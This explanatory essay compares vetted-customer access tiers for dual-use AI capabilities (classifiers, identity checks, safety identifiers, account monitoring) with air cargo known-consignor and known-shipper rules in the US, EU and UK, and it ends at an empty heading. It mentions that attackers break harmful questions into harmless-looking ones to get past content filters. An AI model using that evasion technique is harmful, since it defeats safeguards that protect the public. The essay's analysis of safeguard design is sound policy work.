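# Known-customer tiers for access to frontier AI models, compared with air cargo security

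## What known-customer schemes do in air cargo and in AI access

Under a known-customer scheme, a company or public authority treats customers it has vetted differently from those it does not know. Air cargo depends on such schemes. A manufacturer whose premises and procedures have passed inspection can often send goods to an aircraft with fewer checks, while a stranger's parcel must first pass an X-ray machine or a sniffer dog. Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun doing something that looks similar. OpenAI, through its Daybreak access tiers, and Anthropic, through its Cyber Verification Program, let verified customers use capabilities that they withhold from everyone else because those capabilities could help attackers as well as defenders. Can AI companies decide who gets dangerous capabilities the way aviation decides whose cargo needs fewer checks?

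Nobody seems to have published a proposal to base AI access on the air cargo system, and people who write about AI access tend to borrow from banking instead. The comparison therefore has to start with how each system handles a single parcel or request.

### A parcel from factory to aircraft

When a British maker of surgical instruments sends a box of them abroad by air, the main parties are the shipper, the airline and the forwarder, which collects goods from many shippers and books space on flights. Under the UK version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in May 2022, a regulated agent (an approved forwarder or handler) must screen every consignment before loading. The main exception is for goods that an approved party has already secured and that nobody has been able to interfere with since. Screening here means examining the cargo itself, using at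 least one method from a list that includes hand search, X-ray, explosive detection equipment and dogs.

Suppose the instrument maker is a known consignor, a business that originates cargo for its own account and whose security procedures an authority has approved. Its own trained staff keep unauthorised people away from the box during packing and storage, and seal it so that any tampering would show. The haulier signs a declaration of its security duties and locks or seals the load compartment. At the forwarder's warehouse, the driver shows photo identification and the forwarder checks that the box comes from a known consignor. The forwarder then issues a document listing the contents, the security status, the reason for that status (the code "KC", for known consignor), and who issued it and when. The airline can now load the box even though nobody has X-rayed it.

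If the instrument maker had no approved status, the forwarder would have to screen the box. The forwarder must also screen an approved firm's box if there is any reason to think somebody has tampered with it. Approved status mainly saves the firm time. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee's *Status regulated agent or known consignor* says approved companies get faster access to airports and aircraft. In the United States, the nearest terms are known shipper and indirect air carrier. *Cargo Programs*, from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), explains that the agency requires screening of all cargo on passenger aircraft, whoever sent it.

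### A request from customer to model

Most businesses reach an AI model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its output. For example, when a hospital IT worker types a question into a tool built by a software company, the tool sends the question through the API to the AI provider, and the model's answer returns the same way.

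Safety classifiers sit along that route. They are automated filters that detect risky requests or outputs and block or reroute them. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for an older model, describes classifiers that monitor both inputs and outputs and sometimes flag legitimate requests. For newer models, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what the customer sees when a classifier blocks something. The software receives an ordinary response, marked as a refusal and usually labelled with a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". The refusal can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. If it arrives partway through, the developer should discard the partial text. The developer can also have the same request sent to another model, which for some kinds of request will be less capable. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI can also hold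 back the start of an answer while it runs more checks, and the user sees no text if the answer fails them.

The classifier does roughly the job of the X-ray machine, but the hazard moves in the opposite direction. A dangerous parcel moves from the customer towards the aircraft, whereas a dangerous answer moves from the provider to the customer, and any harm happens later and elsewhere.

### Why the content of a request does not settle the matter

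US law distinguishes vetting a shipper from screening its cargo. The aviation security statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, defines screening as a physical examination or a non-intrusive way of assessing whether cargo poses a threat. It also bars the TSA from approving a screening method that consists only of checking the shipper's identity or its entry in the known shipper database.

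Screening can come close to establishing whether a parcel contains a bomb, because a good enough search will find one whoever the sender is. Under the UK rules, if a screener cannot be reasonably sure, the parcel must be screened again or kept off the aircraft.

Many requests to an AI model contain nothing comparable to find. They call on a dual-use capability, one that helps attackers as well as defenders or researchers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user may want to repair the flaws or exploit them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Immunologists have ordinary reasons to ask this, but somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system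 might ask it too.

Legitimate and malicious users can send identical requests, so a filter that checks only the words will refuse some legitimate users and answer some malicious ones. Wybitul calls these errors over-refusals and under-refusals. Under-refusals are worse than they look, because an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into a series of harmless-looking ones and collect the answers. Letting users explain themselves in the conversation doesn't help much, because they can easily invent an explanation.

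A provider that applies one rule to everybody must either refuse defenders and researchers along with attackers or serve them all. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had been refused answers to dual-use questions. Tiers let the provider relax the strict rule for customers it has checked and keep it for everyone else.

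### What a check on the customer can establish

For this, AI companies borrow a banking practice called know your customer (KYC), which means checking customers' identities and backgrounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that governments require banks to run these checks to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. It suggests that AI developers could vet users of dual-use models similarly, for example by asking for government-issued identification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes KYC for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, describes the practice as verifying a client's identity and intent.

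The second half of that description is a large claim, since a passport only establishes who somebody is. The compute paper goes on to list verified identities, declared purposes, usage logs and checks against watchlists, but a declared purpose is only what the customer chooses to declare. In *Privatizing Registered Traveler* (2006), the security writer Bruce Schneier made the same objection to a US scheme that gave airline passengers faster security checks in return for a background check and a fingerprint. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed the federal building in Oklahoma City, had looked like an upstanding citizen beforehand, and most of the September 11 attackers were on no watch list. Schneier also argued that any scheme with an easier path invites attackers to look for a way onto it. These examples concern passengers, and they show that vetting misses people but not how many it deters.

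Identity checks can make users accountable even though they don't reveal intent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access controls to a model's capability, justifies the checks on the ground that an identifiable person should answer for the use of a powerful model, and that there should be a record of that use and a way to intervene. In Wybitul's scheme, commercial identity checks, which cost less than two dollars per user, serve mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. For the riskier categories, Wybitul would ask for credentials that are harder to get, such as an official certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. Such a certificate is better evidence of a legitimate occupation, but its holder can still have bad intentions.

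Cargo vetting does not really test intent either. The inspector who visits a known consignor checks whether the site, staff and procedures can keep outsiders away from the goods. The people responsible undergo background checks, but judging by the rules, the scheme mainly guards against someone slipping a device into an honest firm's cargo, rather than against a dishonest firm with good security.

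### The four tasks

Because vetting alone leaves this much open, a known-customer scheme in air cargo or AI access has four tasks: vetting customers, protecting what passes between the parties, setting a default for unknown customers, and checking that known customers still deserve trust.

Vetting has to end in a decision with a clear scope. A British firm that wants to become a known consignor submits a written security programme, and an official or an appointed validator then inspects the premises. The approval covers one site and takes effect only once the site's details are in a government database that others in the supply chain can consult. AI approvals can be just as narrow. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an approval for sensitive security work applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Google DeepMind's paper proposes adding a written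 statement of intended use, which the developer would review much as research institutions review protocols for dual-use experiments.

In air cargo, protection is called chain of custody. *Air Cargo Terminology and Vocabulary*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, defines it as the procedures that maintain the integrity of secure cargo from the point where security controls are applied. An AI provider has to protect access rather than a physical shipment, so chain of custody in AI means control over who actually uses the access the provider has granted. This is difficult because the user may be someone the provider has never met. In the hospital example, the provider may have vetted the software company, but the question came from a hospital employee it had never met.

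OpenAI's partial answer is the safety identifier, a stable code that a software company attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains that the code allows activity to be traced to one person, so the whole company is less likely to lose access because of one user's misuse. *Safety checks* recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and warns that blocking a user achieves little if that user can open a new account. A seal on a parcel is stronger in one respect, because it can reveal tampering before the goods reach the aircraft. A safety identifier stays the same if someone else takes over the user's account, and it depends on the software company to assign it honestly.

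How a scheme treats unknown customers determines how much it depends on vetting. ICAO's *The Phase Out of Account Consignors* states that cargo from an unknown consignor undergoes 100 per cent screening before it goes onto a commercial aircraft. Account consignors used to fall between known and unknown. They were partly trusted although no aviation security authority had approved them, and their cargo went through less stringent measures than other cargo. ICAO's council gave states until 30 June 2021 to abolish the category, after which those firms had to seek approval or be treated as unknown consignors.

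An unknown shipper can still get a box onto the flight if it passes screening. An unknown AI customer with a dual-use question may get no answer, or one from a weaker model, because reading the question more closely won't reveal its purpose. Wybitul proposes refusing such questions by default and letting users verify themselves to get answers. To set an upper bound on the inconvenience, Wybitul considered a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and estimated from Anthropic's usage data that it would affect 0.85 per cent of queries. The burden would fall almost entirely on people who work in or study one field.

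Cargo authorities rely on repeat visits to check whether known customers still deserve trust. The UK regulation allows at most five years between revalidations of a known consignor, and under the Civil Aviation Authority's *Known Consignor Scheme* an auditor visits every twelve months. If the authority is no longer satisfied, it must withdraw the status, and the database must show the change within 24 hours. Customers in good standing still face limits. The TSA refuses cargo from anyone who will not consent to a search, and ICAO lets a state treat a consignment as high risk on the basis of specific intelligence, even when the sender is known.

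An AI provider can recheck customers far more often, since every request passes through its own systems. *Safety checks* describes what happens when a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold. The customer first gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off access to the model. An OpenAI help page adds that a run of risky-looking requests can trigger temporary extra checks on everything an account sends, including requests unrelated to security or biology. Approved customers are also subject to these checks, because other safeguards continue to apply after approval.

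Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and these testers send AI models much the same requests as criminal hackers would. OpenAI accepts that its monitoring will sometimes flag legitimate security research, and it tells users on its help page that a notice does not by itself mean they have broken a rule. Someone still has to find out what the customer was doing, and the requests alone may not be enough to tell.

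## The US Known Shipper programme and its turn to universal screening

In the years after the September 11 attacks, the United States accepted checks on shippers in place of checks on their cargo. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act of November 2001 created the TSA and required screening of everything carried on passenger aircraft, including cargo. The TSA met the cargo requirement mainly through a programme called Known Shipper, which let businesses with an established history send goods on passenger flights. Most of those goods went aboard without anyone opening or X-raying them.

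This arrangement, which Congress ended within six years, is the closest air cargo has come to the position of an AI company that receives a dual-use request.

### How a shipper became known

The TSA left the vetting of shippers to airlines and to forwarders, which US law calls indirect air carriers, rather than regulating shippers directly. Under the TSA's *Air Cargo Security Requirements* (2006), the rule that gave the programme its later form, an airline or forwarder contacts a customer to qualify it as a known shipper and lists each of the customer's locations separately. The criteria are secret, and the TSA holds that the shipper has no need to know them.

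At first every airline and forwarder kept its own list, so a manufacturer already known to one carrier had to go through the process again with the next. Government Technology put the number of private lists at about 4,000. In February 2004 the TSA opened a voluntary central database. An airline could look up an unfamiliar shipper, and if the shipper was known, the airline received an identification number for it and could accept its goods for a passenger flight. The system also checked shippers against a list of restricted entities and warned the airline of any match.

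A business without known-shipper status could not send goods on passenger aircraft, but it could still send them by air, because the requirements did not apply to cargo that travelled only on all-cargo aircraft. In 2004, all-cargo aircraft carried about 17 billion of the 23 billion pounds of air cargo moved within the United States, and passenger aircraft carried the rest.

Airlines often relied on freight forwarders to vet shippers. About 80 per cent of shippers used forwarders, and an airline could accept a forwarder's certification that goods came from a known shipper, even if the airline had never dealt with that shipper.

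The TSA defined screening broadly, as a systematic evaluation of whether a person or property poses a threat. This included physical inspection, but also consulting what a carrier or forwarder knew about the shipper, which the agency called an "information-based method of screening". Under this definition, a shipment could satisfy the 2001 law even if nobody had inspected it.

From November 2003, the TSA required airlines to physically inspect a random share of their cargo, and in 2005, on instructions from Congress, it tripled the share for passenger aircraft. It also kept the percentages secret.

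### The audit of 2005

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme between June 2004 and September 2005. For *Aviation Security* (2005), it interviewed TSA officials and people in the cargo industry, visited 12 airports and analysed the TSA's inspection records. It did not choose the airports at random, so its observations there may not hold elsewhere. Its figures from the TSA's national records are more reliable.

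The TSA estimated that there were about 1.5 million known shippers, but the central database held only about 400,000. The other 1.1 million had received some vetting from the airline or forwarder that listed them, but the TSA had no central record of them and could not check them itself. GAO also found that the records in the database might be unreliable, and that the TSA had not taken the steps needed to identify shippers who might pose a threat.

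More complete records would not have fixed the other problem, which was the test for becoming a known shipper. GAO concluded that the eligibility criteria might not by themselves stop terrorists from qualifying. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because the criteria are secret, but it is plausible, since an attacker with enough time and money can run a real business and build up a shipping history. The finding is not evidence that anyone had done this. Local TSA officials and groups representing airlines, pilots and law enforcement similarly told the auditors that the programme offered some security benefit but was not enough on its own.

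Random inspection was supposed to help with this, but the TSA had exempted some cargo that it thought posed no significant risk because of its nature or size. The auditors watched workers load and unload aircraft at four airports, and a considerable amount of the cargo was exempt. Some airline staff and local TSA officials thought the exemptions could create a weakness. Someone who obtained known-shipper status and knew which goods were exempt could have avoided physical inspection entirely.

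Between January 2003 and January 2005, the TSA carried out 36,635 cargo inspections and found 4,343 violations, 72 per cent of them by forwarders. Inspectors found violations in more than 40 per cent of forwarder inspections and less than 10 per cent of airline inspections. From November 2001 to September 2004, they visited about 83 per cent of airline cargo stations but only 49 per cent of forwarder facilities.

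A violation was not necessarily dangerous. The largest category was forwarders' failure to follow their own security programmes, which TSA officials attributed partly to unfamiliarity with the rules. Even so, airlines were accepting these companies' certifications. The TSA dealt with almost 60 per cent of all violations through on-site advice and training. It recommended civil penalties for 185 and had issued 11 by the time of the audit, with most of the rest still pending. GAO found that the TSA had never assessed whether this mostly cooperative approach improved compliance.

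An earlier GAO audit, *Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements for the Air Cargo System* (December 2002), had drawn attention to possible tampering at the handoffs between the shipper and the aircraft. Vetting the shipper does not protect against someone who gets at the cargo in a lorry or a warehouse. Cargo thefts, estimated at billions of dollars a year, suggested that people did get at it, and GAO treated them as a sign of weak security.

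### Why the TSA kept it

TSA officials answered the criticism by saying that Known Shipper was one of several layers of security. The others included random inspections, checks of cockpit crew against terrorist watch lists, and controls on access to aircraft and cargo areas. Most cargo went uninspected, but the random inspections were meant to deter attackers by being unpredictable.

The 2006 rule addressed the gaps in the database by requiring airlines and forwarders to submit their known shippers to it. The TSA would vet the entries electronically, partly by matching them against publicly available information. UPS and FedEx objected that a compulsory database would weaken security and might reveal their customers to competitors. The TSA replied that a company could query only one shipper at a time, and that a central list would let the agency investigate shippers further. The TSA's 2008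 web page *Air Cargo* presented the database as a systematic way to assess risk and establish that shippers were legitimate.

The TSA had also asked for comments on inspecting all cargo. Most who responded on this point, including airlines and forwarders, thought it impractical in an industry that depends on just-in-time delivery, while the pilots' union and the Teamsters supported it. The agency sided with the majority, and its own cost estimates help explain why. Over ten years, it expected the database to cost $24.5 million and physical inspection of just part of the cargo on passenger flights to cost about $1.49 billion, roughly sixty times as much.

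The argument from cost and speed was good, but the argument from layers was weaker because the layers were not independent. The TSA planned to replace random inspection with a computer system that would pick out higher-risk shipments, using the Known Shipper database among other sources. A bad actor with a clean record in that database could therefore pass the vetting and also avoid being selected for inspection. GAO recommended that the TSA make sure the data were complete, accurate and current before relying on them.

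### Congress requires physical screening

Congress introduced the present bar on counting an identity check as screening in the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007. The Act required a system for physically screening 50 per cent of cargo on passenger aircraft by February 2009 and 100 per cent by August 2010, at a level of security comparable to that for checked baggage. The TSA added an intermediate step of 75 per cent from May 2010. It also dropped most of the old exemptions for domestic cargo, including those for shrink-wrapped skids and sealed pharmaceuticals.

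The main difficulty was where to screen the cargo. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), the TSA concluded that having airlines do all the screening at airports would cause serious backlogs and delay flights. It considered running its own screening centres at airports, but they had too little space. It therefore set up the voluntary Certified Cargo Screening Program, which allowed manufacturers, warehouses, forwarders and others to screen cargo before it reached the airport.

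Known shippers' cargo had been able to fly without physical examination, but under this programme certified shippers' cargo had to be examined like everyone else's, although the shippers could do this in their own buildings.

Certification required more than a trading history. An applicant had to submit its training for approval, adopt a security programme approved by the TSA, appoint a security coordinator and put certain employees through TSA background checks. The TSA or an approved validation firm then assessed the facility. Once certified, the company had to use approved screening methods, protect the cargo from tampering until it reached the airline, and requalify every 36 months. Under TSA guidance, the agency may still screen cargo that a shipper has screened itself.

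Screening their own cargo appealed to some businesses. Drug companies did not want strangers at an airport opening sealed medicines, and the TSA also courted funeral homes and producers of perishable food. TSA officials said most shippers could search goods by hand while packing them, without expensive machines.

Few signed up. GAO tracked the share of domestic passenger cargo, by weight, that each group reported screening, and compared it with the mix the TSA considered ideal. The "independent facilities" in the table are companies that screen other firms' cargo for a fee.

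| Who did the screening | February 2009 | March 2010 | TSA's ideal for August 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shippers and independent facilities | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Forwarders | 19% | 32% | 33% |
| Airlines, with some help from TSA staff and dogs | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| All domestic passenger cargo | 59% | 68% | 100% |

(Rounding means that some columns do not add up exactly.)

Forwarders had almost reached their share, but shippers and independent facilities would have had to increase theirs more than sixteenfold in five months. By 1 March 2010, 583 entities of all kinds had joined, compared with about 5,600 that the TSA had predicted in its rule for the programme. TSA officials later doubted that prediction, so the shortfall may be due as much to the forecast as to the programme.

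The reasons were mostly commercial. Until the full requirement took effect, airlines could meet their targets by screening loose boxes, which are easy to screen, and not the large pallets. Most airlines screened for free to keep customers during a downturn, so a shipper that joined would have taken on work that it could usually get done at no charge. Small forwarders, which made up 80 per cent of forwarding companies but handled only 20 per cent of the cargo, were likely to find the equipment and staff too expensive. The independent facilities were supposed to serve these firms but had trouble finding customers.

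About 76 per cent of domestic cargo on passenger flights travelled on wide-body aircraft, where workers commonly load goods in bulk containers or on large pallets. The TSA had approved no technology that could screen these once they were packed, and in May 2010 it stopped accepting dogs as the primary check on them, so someone had to screen the contents before packing or take the load apart to screen them.

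### Checking the companies that do the screening

Letting industry do the screening also gave the TSA many more companies to supervise. It planned to inspect each certified facility fully at least twice a year, but between a quarter and a third of the facilities had not had a single full inspection. GAO found one forwarder that believed it could screen on some days and not others, although the TSA required screening every day. Another had assembled its training on explosive detection equipment from material it found on the internet. GAO learned of these cases on site visits and did not know how common such mistakes were.

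The companies themselves reported the figures in the table. TSA inspectors looked at screening logs during visits but did not compare them with the reported totals, and senior officials said that doing so would be a significant burden on the industry. GAO considered the data good enough for a general indication of screening levels but urged the TSA to verify them, because the agency was using them to tell Congress that it had met the 50 per cent target.

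Screening cargo away from the airport also made chain of custody more important, because a box screened at a factory still had to travel to the aircraft. The weakness at handoffs that auditors had described in 2002 remained. The TSA told certified companies when and how to use tamper-evident seals, but set no standards for the seals. In 2009 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had reported that people without the required background checks were handling and transporting air cargo.

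The TSA did not require physical screening of cargo transferred from inbound international flights to domestic ones, partly because it considered the inbound flight similar to a screening method it had approved until recently. Industry estimates put this transferred cargo at about 30 per cent of domestic cargo. The TSA also expected to miss the August 2010 deadline for inbound cargo, and was exploring the use of advance shipment data to select consignments for screening abroad.

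GAO wanted the TSA to have a contingency plan in case too few companies joined, and suggested that the agency might have to make participation compulsory for some of them. The TSA refused, saying it needed no such plan because unscreened domestic cargo would not fly on passenger aircraft after the deadline. That protected passengers and put the commercial risk on the industry. The TSA expected short delays at only 18 major airports, but those airports handled 65 per cent of domestic cargo carried on passenger aircraft.

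### What known-shipper status decides today

The Known Shipper programme continued after universal screening began. The TSA still approves known shippers through a central system, and a business needs that approval to send cargo on passenger aircraft, but approval no longer exempts its cargo from physical screening. The published US rules for passenger flights are therefore stricter than ICAO's minimum, which allows cargo from unknown senders once it has been screened.

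Under 49 C.F.R. § 1544.239, a US airline must determine a shipper's "validity and integrity" and keep known shippers' cargo separate from unknown shippers' cargo. The equivalent rule for foreign airlines loading cargo in the United States, 49 C.F.R. § 1546.215, requires them both to vet the shipper and to ensure that cargo is screened or inspected.

The routine paperwork for establishing a shipper's "validity and integrity" is light. The TSA's *Air Cargo Security Requirements* (2024), which justifies the agency's collection of this information, estimates that airlines and forwarders make about 800,000 electronic submissions a year. Each contains a name, an address and a telephone number, and takes about two minutes. In roughly 1,400 cases a year, the system cannot take a shipper's details, and the airline or forwarder must complete a form recording a visit to the premises, which takes about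 an hour. The TSA also spends $6.5 million a year on outside firms that vet the businesses. The secret criteria may require more of carriers than these forms show, but the data in a routine entry are better suited to confirming that a business exists at an address than to finding out what its owners intend.

There is a reasonable case for keeping even a modest check of this kind, because screening also misses things. In July 2009 a Department of Homeland Security pilot found that one common method, swabbing the outside of a package for explosive residue, was poor at detecting explosives in cargo. TSA officials disputed the result, and GAO called for more study. If the pilot was right, some of the cargo counted as screened had undergone a fairly weak test, so knowing who had sent it was still useful.

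The TSA has since reduced the paperwork for forwarders, who do much of the vetting. Its *Frequency of Renewal Cycle for Indirect Air Carrier Security Programs*, a rule in force since 11 March 2024, requires them to renew their security programmes every three years instead of every year. According to FreightWaves' *TSA rule change provides regulatory relief to air logistics providers*, the change affects about 3,800 companies and should save the industry about $5.5 million over ten years.

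The pilots' union opposed the change. It argued that forwarders' high staff turnover made yearly audits and training checks necessary, and that four hours of paperwork a year was not a great burden. The TSA answered that renewal and inspection are separate, and that every forwarder would still receive at least one comprehensive inspection every three years and two targeted inspections in each of the other years.

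## Known consignors and regulated agents in the EU and UK

The EU and the UK still allow a vetted business to send unscreened cargo on passenger flights, which the United States stopped allowing for domestic cargo in 2010. In return, they require much more than a trading history. The TSA once estimated that the United States had 1.5 million known shippers. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Aviation Security (Air Cargo Agents) Regulations 2024* (2024), the UK had 414 known consignor sites in October 2023, and 457 sites belonging to regulated agents, the approved forwarders and handlers that secure and screen cargo. The larger American economy explains only a small part of the gap.

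ICAO's security manual bases a secure supply chain on six pillars: facility security, personnel security, training, screening, chain of custody and oversight. By approving forwarders and manufacturers, authorities spread the security work along the route, so airports do not have to screen everything. A known consignor's goods are exempt from screening, so keeping explosives out of them depends on the other five pillars.

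### Getting a factory approved

A manufacturer in the EU applies to its national aviation security authority with a written security programme, which explains how the site will comply with the rules and how the company will check that it does. The authority gives the applicant the inspection checklist in advance. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, a "no" on certain questions is an automatic fail, and the remaining questions help the inspector form a general picture of the site. A company that fails is told why and advised what to fix. The blank checklist is public, but a completed one is classified, presumably because it would show an intruder the site's weak points.

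Early on, the inspector works out where goods become "identifiable" as air cargo. A warehouse may hold thousands of identical pumps, most of which will leave by road or sea. Until somebody picks a pump for an air order, a saboteur cannot tell which one will fly. After that, the saboteur could find out, so the company must protect the pump from then on. This also keeps the scheme affordable for a factory that sends only a small part of its output by air.

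The inspector then follows the goods through packing, storage and despatch. The checklist covers fences, access points, alarms and whether the cameras record. It also covers the packaging, which must be robust and show any tampering. The checklist includes where the company keeps its seals and security tape, because anyone who can get a new seal can open a box and reseal it.

Everyone with access to identifiable air cargo, including agency staff and drivers, must pass either a pre-employment check or a fuller background check. The person in charge of security must always pass the background check, which covers criminal records. The inspector interviews whoever handles recruitment and asks for evidence of the procedure. A later amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1255* (2024), raised the training requirement. Staff who can reach secured cargo unsupervised now need proper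 security training, while drivers with no access or only supervised access need only general awareness training.

Finally, somebody at the company signs a declaration agreeing to unannounced inspections, promising to report important changes within ten working days and accepting full responsibility. By the next working day, the authority enters the site in the EU's supply chain database and gives the site a unique identifier. It must inspect the site again within five years.

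### The British version

The UK inherited these rules when it left the EU. Ministers could give binding security directions to regulated agents but generally not to known consignors, whose official list was based on inherited EU law. *The Aviation Security (Air Cargo Agents) Regulations 2024* (2024) closed this gap in March 2024 by putting both on a single list.

A company now applies separately for each site, so that problems at one do not count against the others. Besides submitting a security programme, it must disclose certain criminal convictions of the people named in the application, but only those under two aviation and maritime security laws, so a fraud conviction need not be disclosed. The Secretary of State must be satisfied that the programme is reasonable, that the applicant can probably comply with directions, and that the site handles air cargo or is about to. The Civil Aviation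 Authority (CAA) must also have visited the site.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) aims to process an application within four weeks and to make its first visit within six weeks of the company saying it is ready. It wants someone from human resources there so the auditor can see the recruitment records. Approval lasts 12 months. The CAA must receive a renewal application at least six weeks (42 days) before the approval expires, but the 2024 regulations only protect a company from removal during the wait if it applied at least 56 days before. A company that relied on the CAA's deadline could therefore be removed from the list before its renewal was decided.

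Under the British regulations, a known consignor's listing lasts at most 18 months. The older text allowed five years, as the EU still does. A regulated agent's listing can last up to five years. When the Department for Transport consulted the industry in 2023, some respondents wanted the longer period for known consignors too. Another thought regulated agents should get less than five years, because they are the "gatekeepers to the aircraft". The department replied that the two groups carry different risks and that not every regulated agent gets the full five years, but it did not explain how the risks differ. The difference may be that handling cargo is a regulated agent's main business, whereas a known consignor might be a drug company that sends 5 per cent of a product by air and could more easily neglect its security routines.

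The grounds for removing a company from the British list include giving materially false information in the application, failing to follow a direction and failing to report a change within seven days. Unless the company has asked to leave, the Secretary of State must first give it notice and consider anything it submits within 28 days. In most cases, a removed company must wait three months before reapplying. The regulations do not allow the Secretary of State to suspend a listing during the notice period, but he or she can issue a direction ordering specific security measures. Under the EU rule, by contrast, an authority that is no longer satisfied must withdraw the company's status.

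The Department for Transport's *The Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations 2026* will revoke what remains of the EU text in the UK on 25 January 2027. The department says that security policy will not change. The government has been moving the detailed rules into directions addressed to the companies concerned.

### From the packing bench to the aircraft

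Suppose a Dutch company sends a medical pump to Singapore in January 2027. A warehouse worker picks the pump for an air order. Trained staff check it, pack it in a strong box and seal it with numbered security tape kept in a locked cupboard. They check the box again before it leaves.

Until 31 December 2026, EU law allows any haulier that has signed a declaration of its security duties to move secured cargo by road. From 1 January 2027, only a regulated agent, the known consignor itself or an approved haulier may do so. Manufacturers and forwarders often outsource this transport, and the European Commission wanted authorities to have a clearer view of the hauliers and more control over them.

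A haulier gains approval much as a manufacturer does, by submitting a security programme and passing an inspection. The inspector has to visit only one of the haulier's operating locations. A new applicant can start work after a paperwork review and a thorough interview, but that approval lasts one year, and the authority must visit within that time. The security programme must explain how the haulier will spot insider threats, including staff who have become radicalised.

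The driver or a colleague searches the load compartment just before loading, then locks or seals it. The driver must not make unscheduled stops. If one is unavoidable, the driver must check the load and seals afterwards and report any sign of interference to a supervisor and the recipient. The haulier may pass the job only to another approved haulier or a regulated agent. Without that rule, an approved company could win the contract and give the work to a driver nobody had checked.

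At the forwarder's warehouse, staff check the sender's status and the driver's identity. Since May 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has also required them to examine the outside of every consignment for signs of tampering or anything else suspicious. The pump gets no other examination at the warehouse. If the driver has no valid identification, the forwarder must reject the consignment or apply extra measures, which are detailed in a decision that the Commission does not publish.

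The forwarder now issues the security declaration, which gives the pump the status "SPX", meaning it is secure enough for passenger aircraft. The status "SCO" would restrict it to all-cargo and all-mail aircraft. The declaration also gives the reason for the status, which here is "KC", for "known consignor". If the forwarder had X-rayed the box, the reason would be "XRY", so a reader can tell whether someone examined the cargo or relied on the sender's approval.

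That information may not appear in the accompanying paperwork when the forwarder combines the pump with other customers' goods. The paperwork need only identify the forwarder and the combined load and give the load's security status. The forwarder keeps the details of each item on file, but only for the duration of the flight or 24 hours, whichever is longer. An investigator who learned of a problem a week later might not find them.

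A known consignor may also deliver straight to the aircraft, but this is uncommon. Most of its cargo goes through a regulated agent, which loads it alongside goods the agent has had to screen. According to the Department for Transport, around 60 per cent of UK air cargo and mail travels in the holds of passenger aircraft.

### How a consignment loses its secure status

A regulated agent must screen the pump if there is any reason to believe it was unprotected at any point after packing, even if it shows no signs of tampering. Similarly, ICAO treats cargo that is poorly protected during road transport as having left the secure supply chain, so it must be screened before it can go on an aircraft.

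A known consignor can also take its own goods out of the secure chain. If it did not apply its security controls, it must tell the forwarder, which then screens the goods. It must do the same with goods it sends for someone else, because its approval covers only goods it originates. It must also keep those goods apart from its own and mark where they came from. Without these rules, an approved manufacturer could sell other companies the use of its status.

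If a consignment shows signs of significant tampering, or looks suspect for another reason, the forwarder must treat it as high-risk cargo, which has to meet separate requirements. In milder cases, a lapse means that the shipment is scanned and somewhat delayed. A warehouse manager who finds that somebody left the storage area unlocked overnight therefore has little to lose on that shipment by admitting it.

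The EU accepts unpredictability as a substitute for screening in one situation. A forwarder that stores a manufacturer's stock, and has had sole responsibility for it, can pick an item and send it by air unscreened, provided the manufacturer had no part in the choice and could not have predicted that the item would fly. Someone who had planted a device in a box would therefore have no good way to get that box onto an aircraft.

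This system works well enough for goods that a machine or a dog can check, but some goods can't be checked by either. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) covers hermetically sealed containers, which let no particles or vapour escape, where the container or its contents seriously hamper detection. A forwarder or airline may accept such a container if it comes from a known consignor, if a regulated agent picked it unpredictably from stock, or if it comes from a retailer with a special approval, which requires proper security at both the retailer's site and the original manufacturer's. Until the end of 2027, national authorities may also allow a mixture of screening and other controls.

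Here the cargo system has much the same problem as an AI company with a dual-use request, because examining the item does not settle whether it is safe. Once the temporary option ends, an unknown sender will have almost no direct way to get such a container onto an aircraft. Even a known consignor loses the usual fallback, because the forwarder cannot use a scan to clear a sealed container that somebody has left unguarded.

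### Account consignors, a weaker kind of trust

Account consignor status was easier to get. ICAO's manual describes an account consignor as a business that sends its own goods, but only on all-cargo aircraft. If the goods later had to move to a passenger flight, somebody had to screen them first.

Forwarders and airlines chose their own account consignors, so a forwarder was judging the security of a customer that paid it and risked losing that customer if it was too strict. Forwarders and airlines kept a register of these customers and of the people allowed to deliver for them, and were supposed to carry out audits. The status lapsed after two years without a shipment. The US programme had similarly left vetting to airlines and forwarders, but it did not limit the goods to cargo aircraft as the account consignor rules did. That limit reduced the number of people at risk but did not protect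 the crew.

The EU stopped new designations of account consignors with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/815* (2017), which refers to a recommendation from ICAO. Existing ones could become known consignors or regulated agents. Those that did neither lost their status no later than 30 June 2021, ICAO's deadline.

### Cargo from outside Europe

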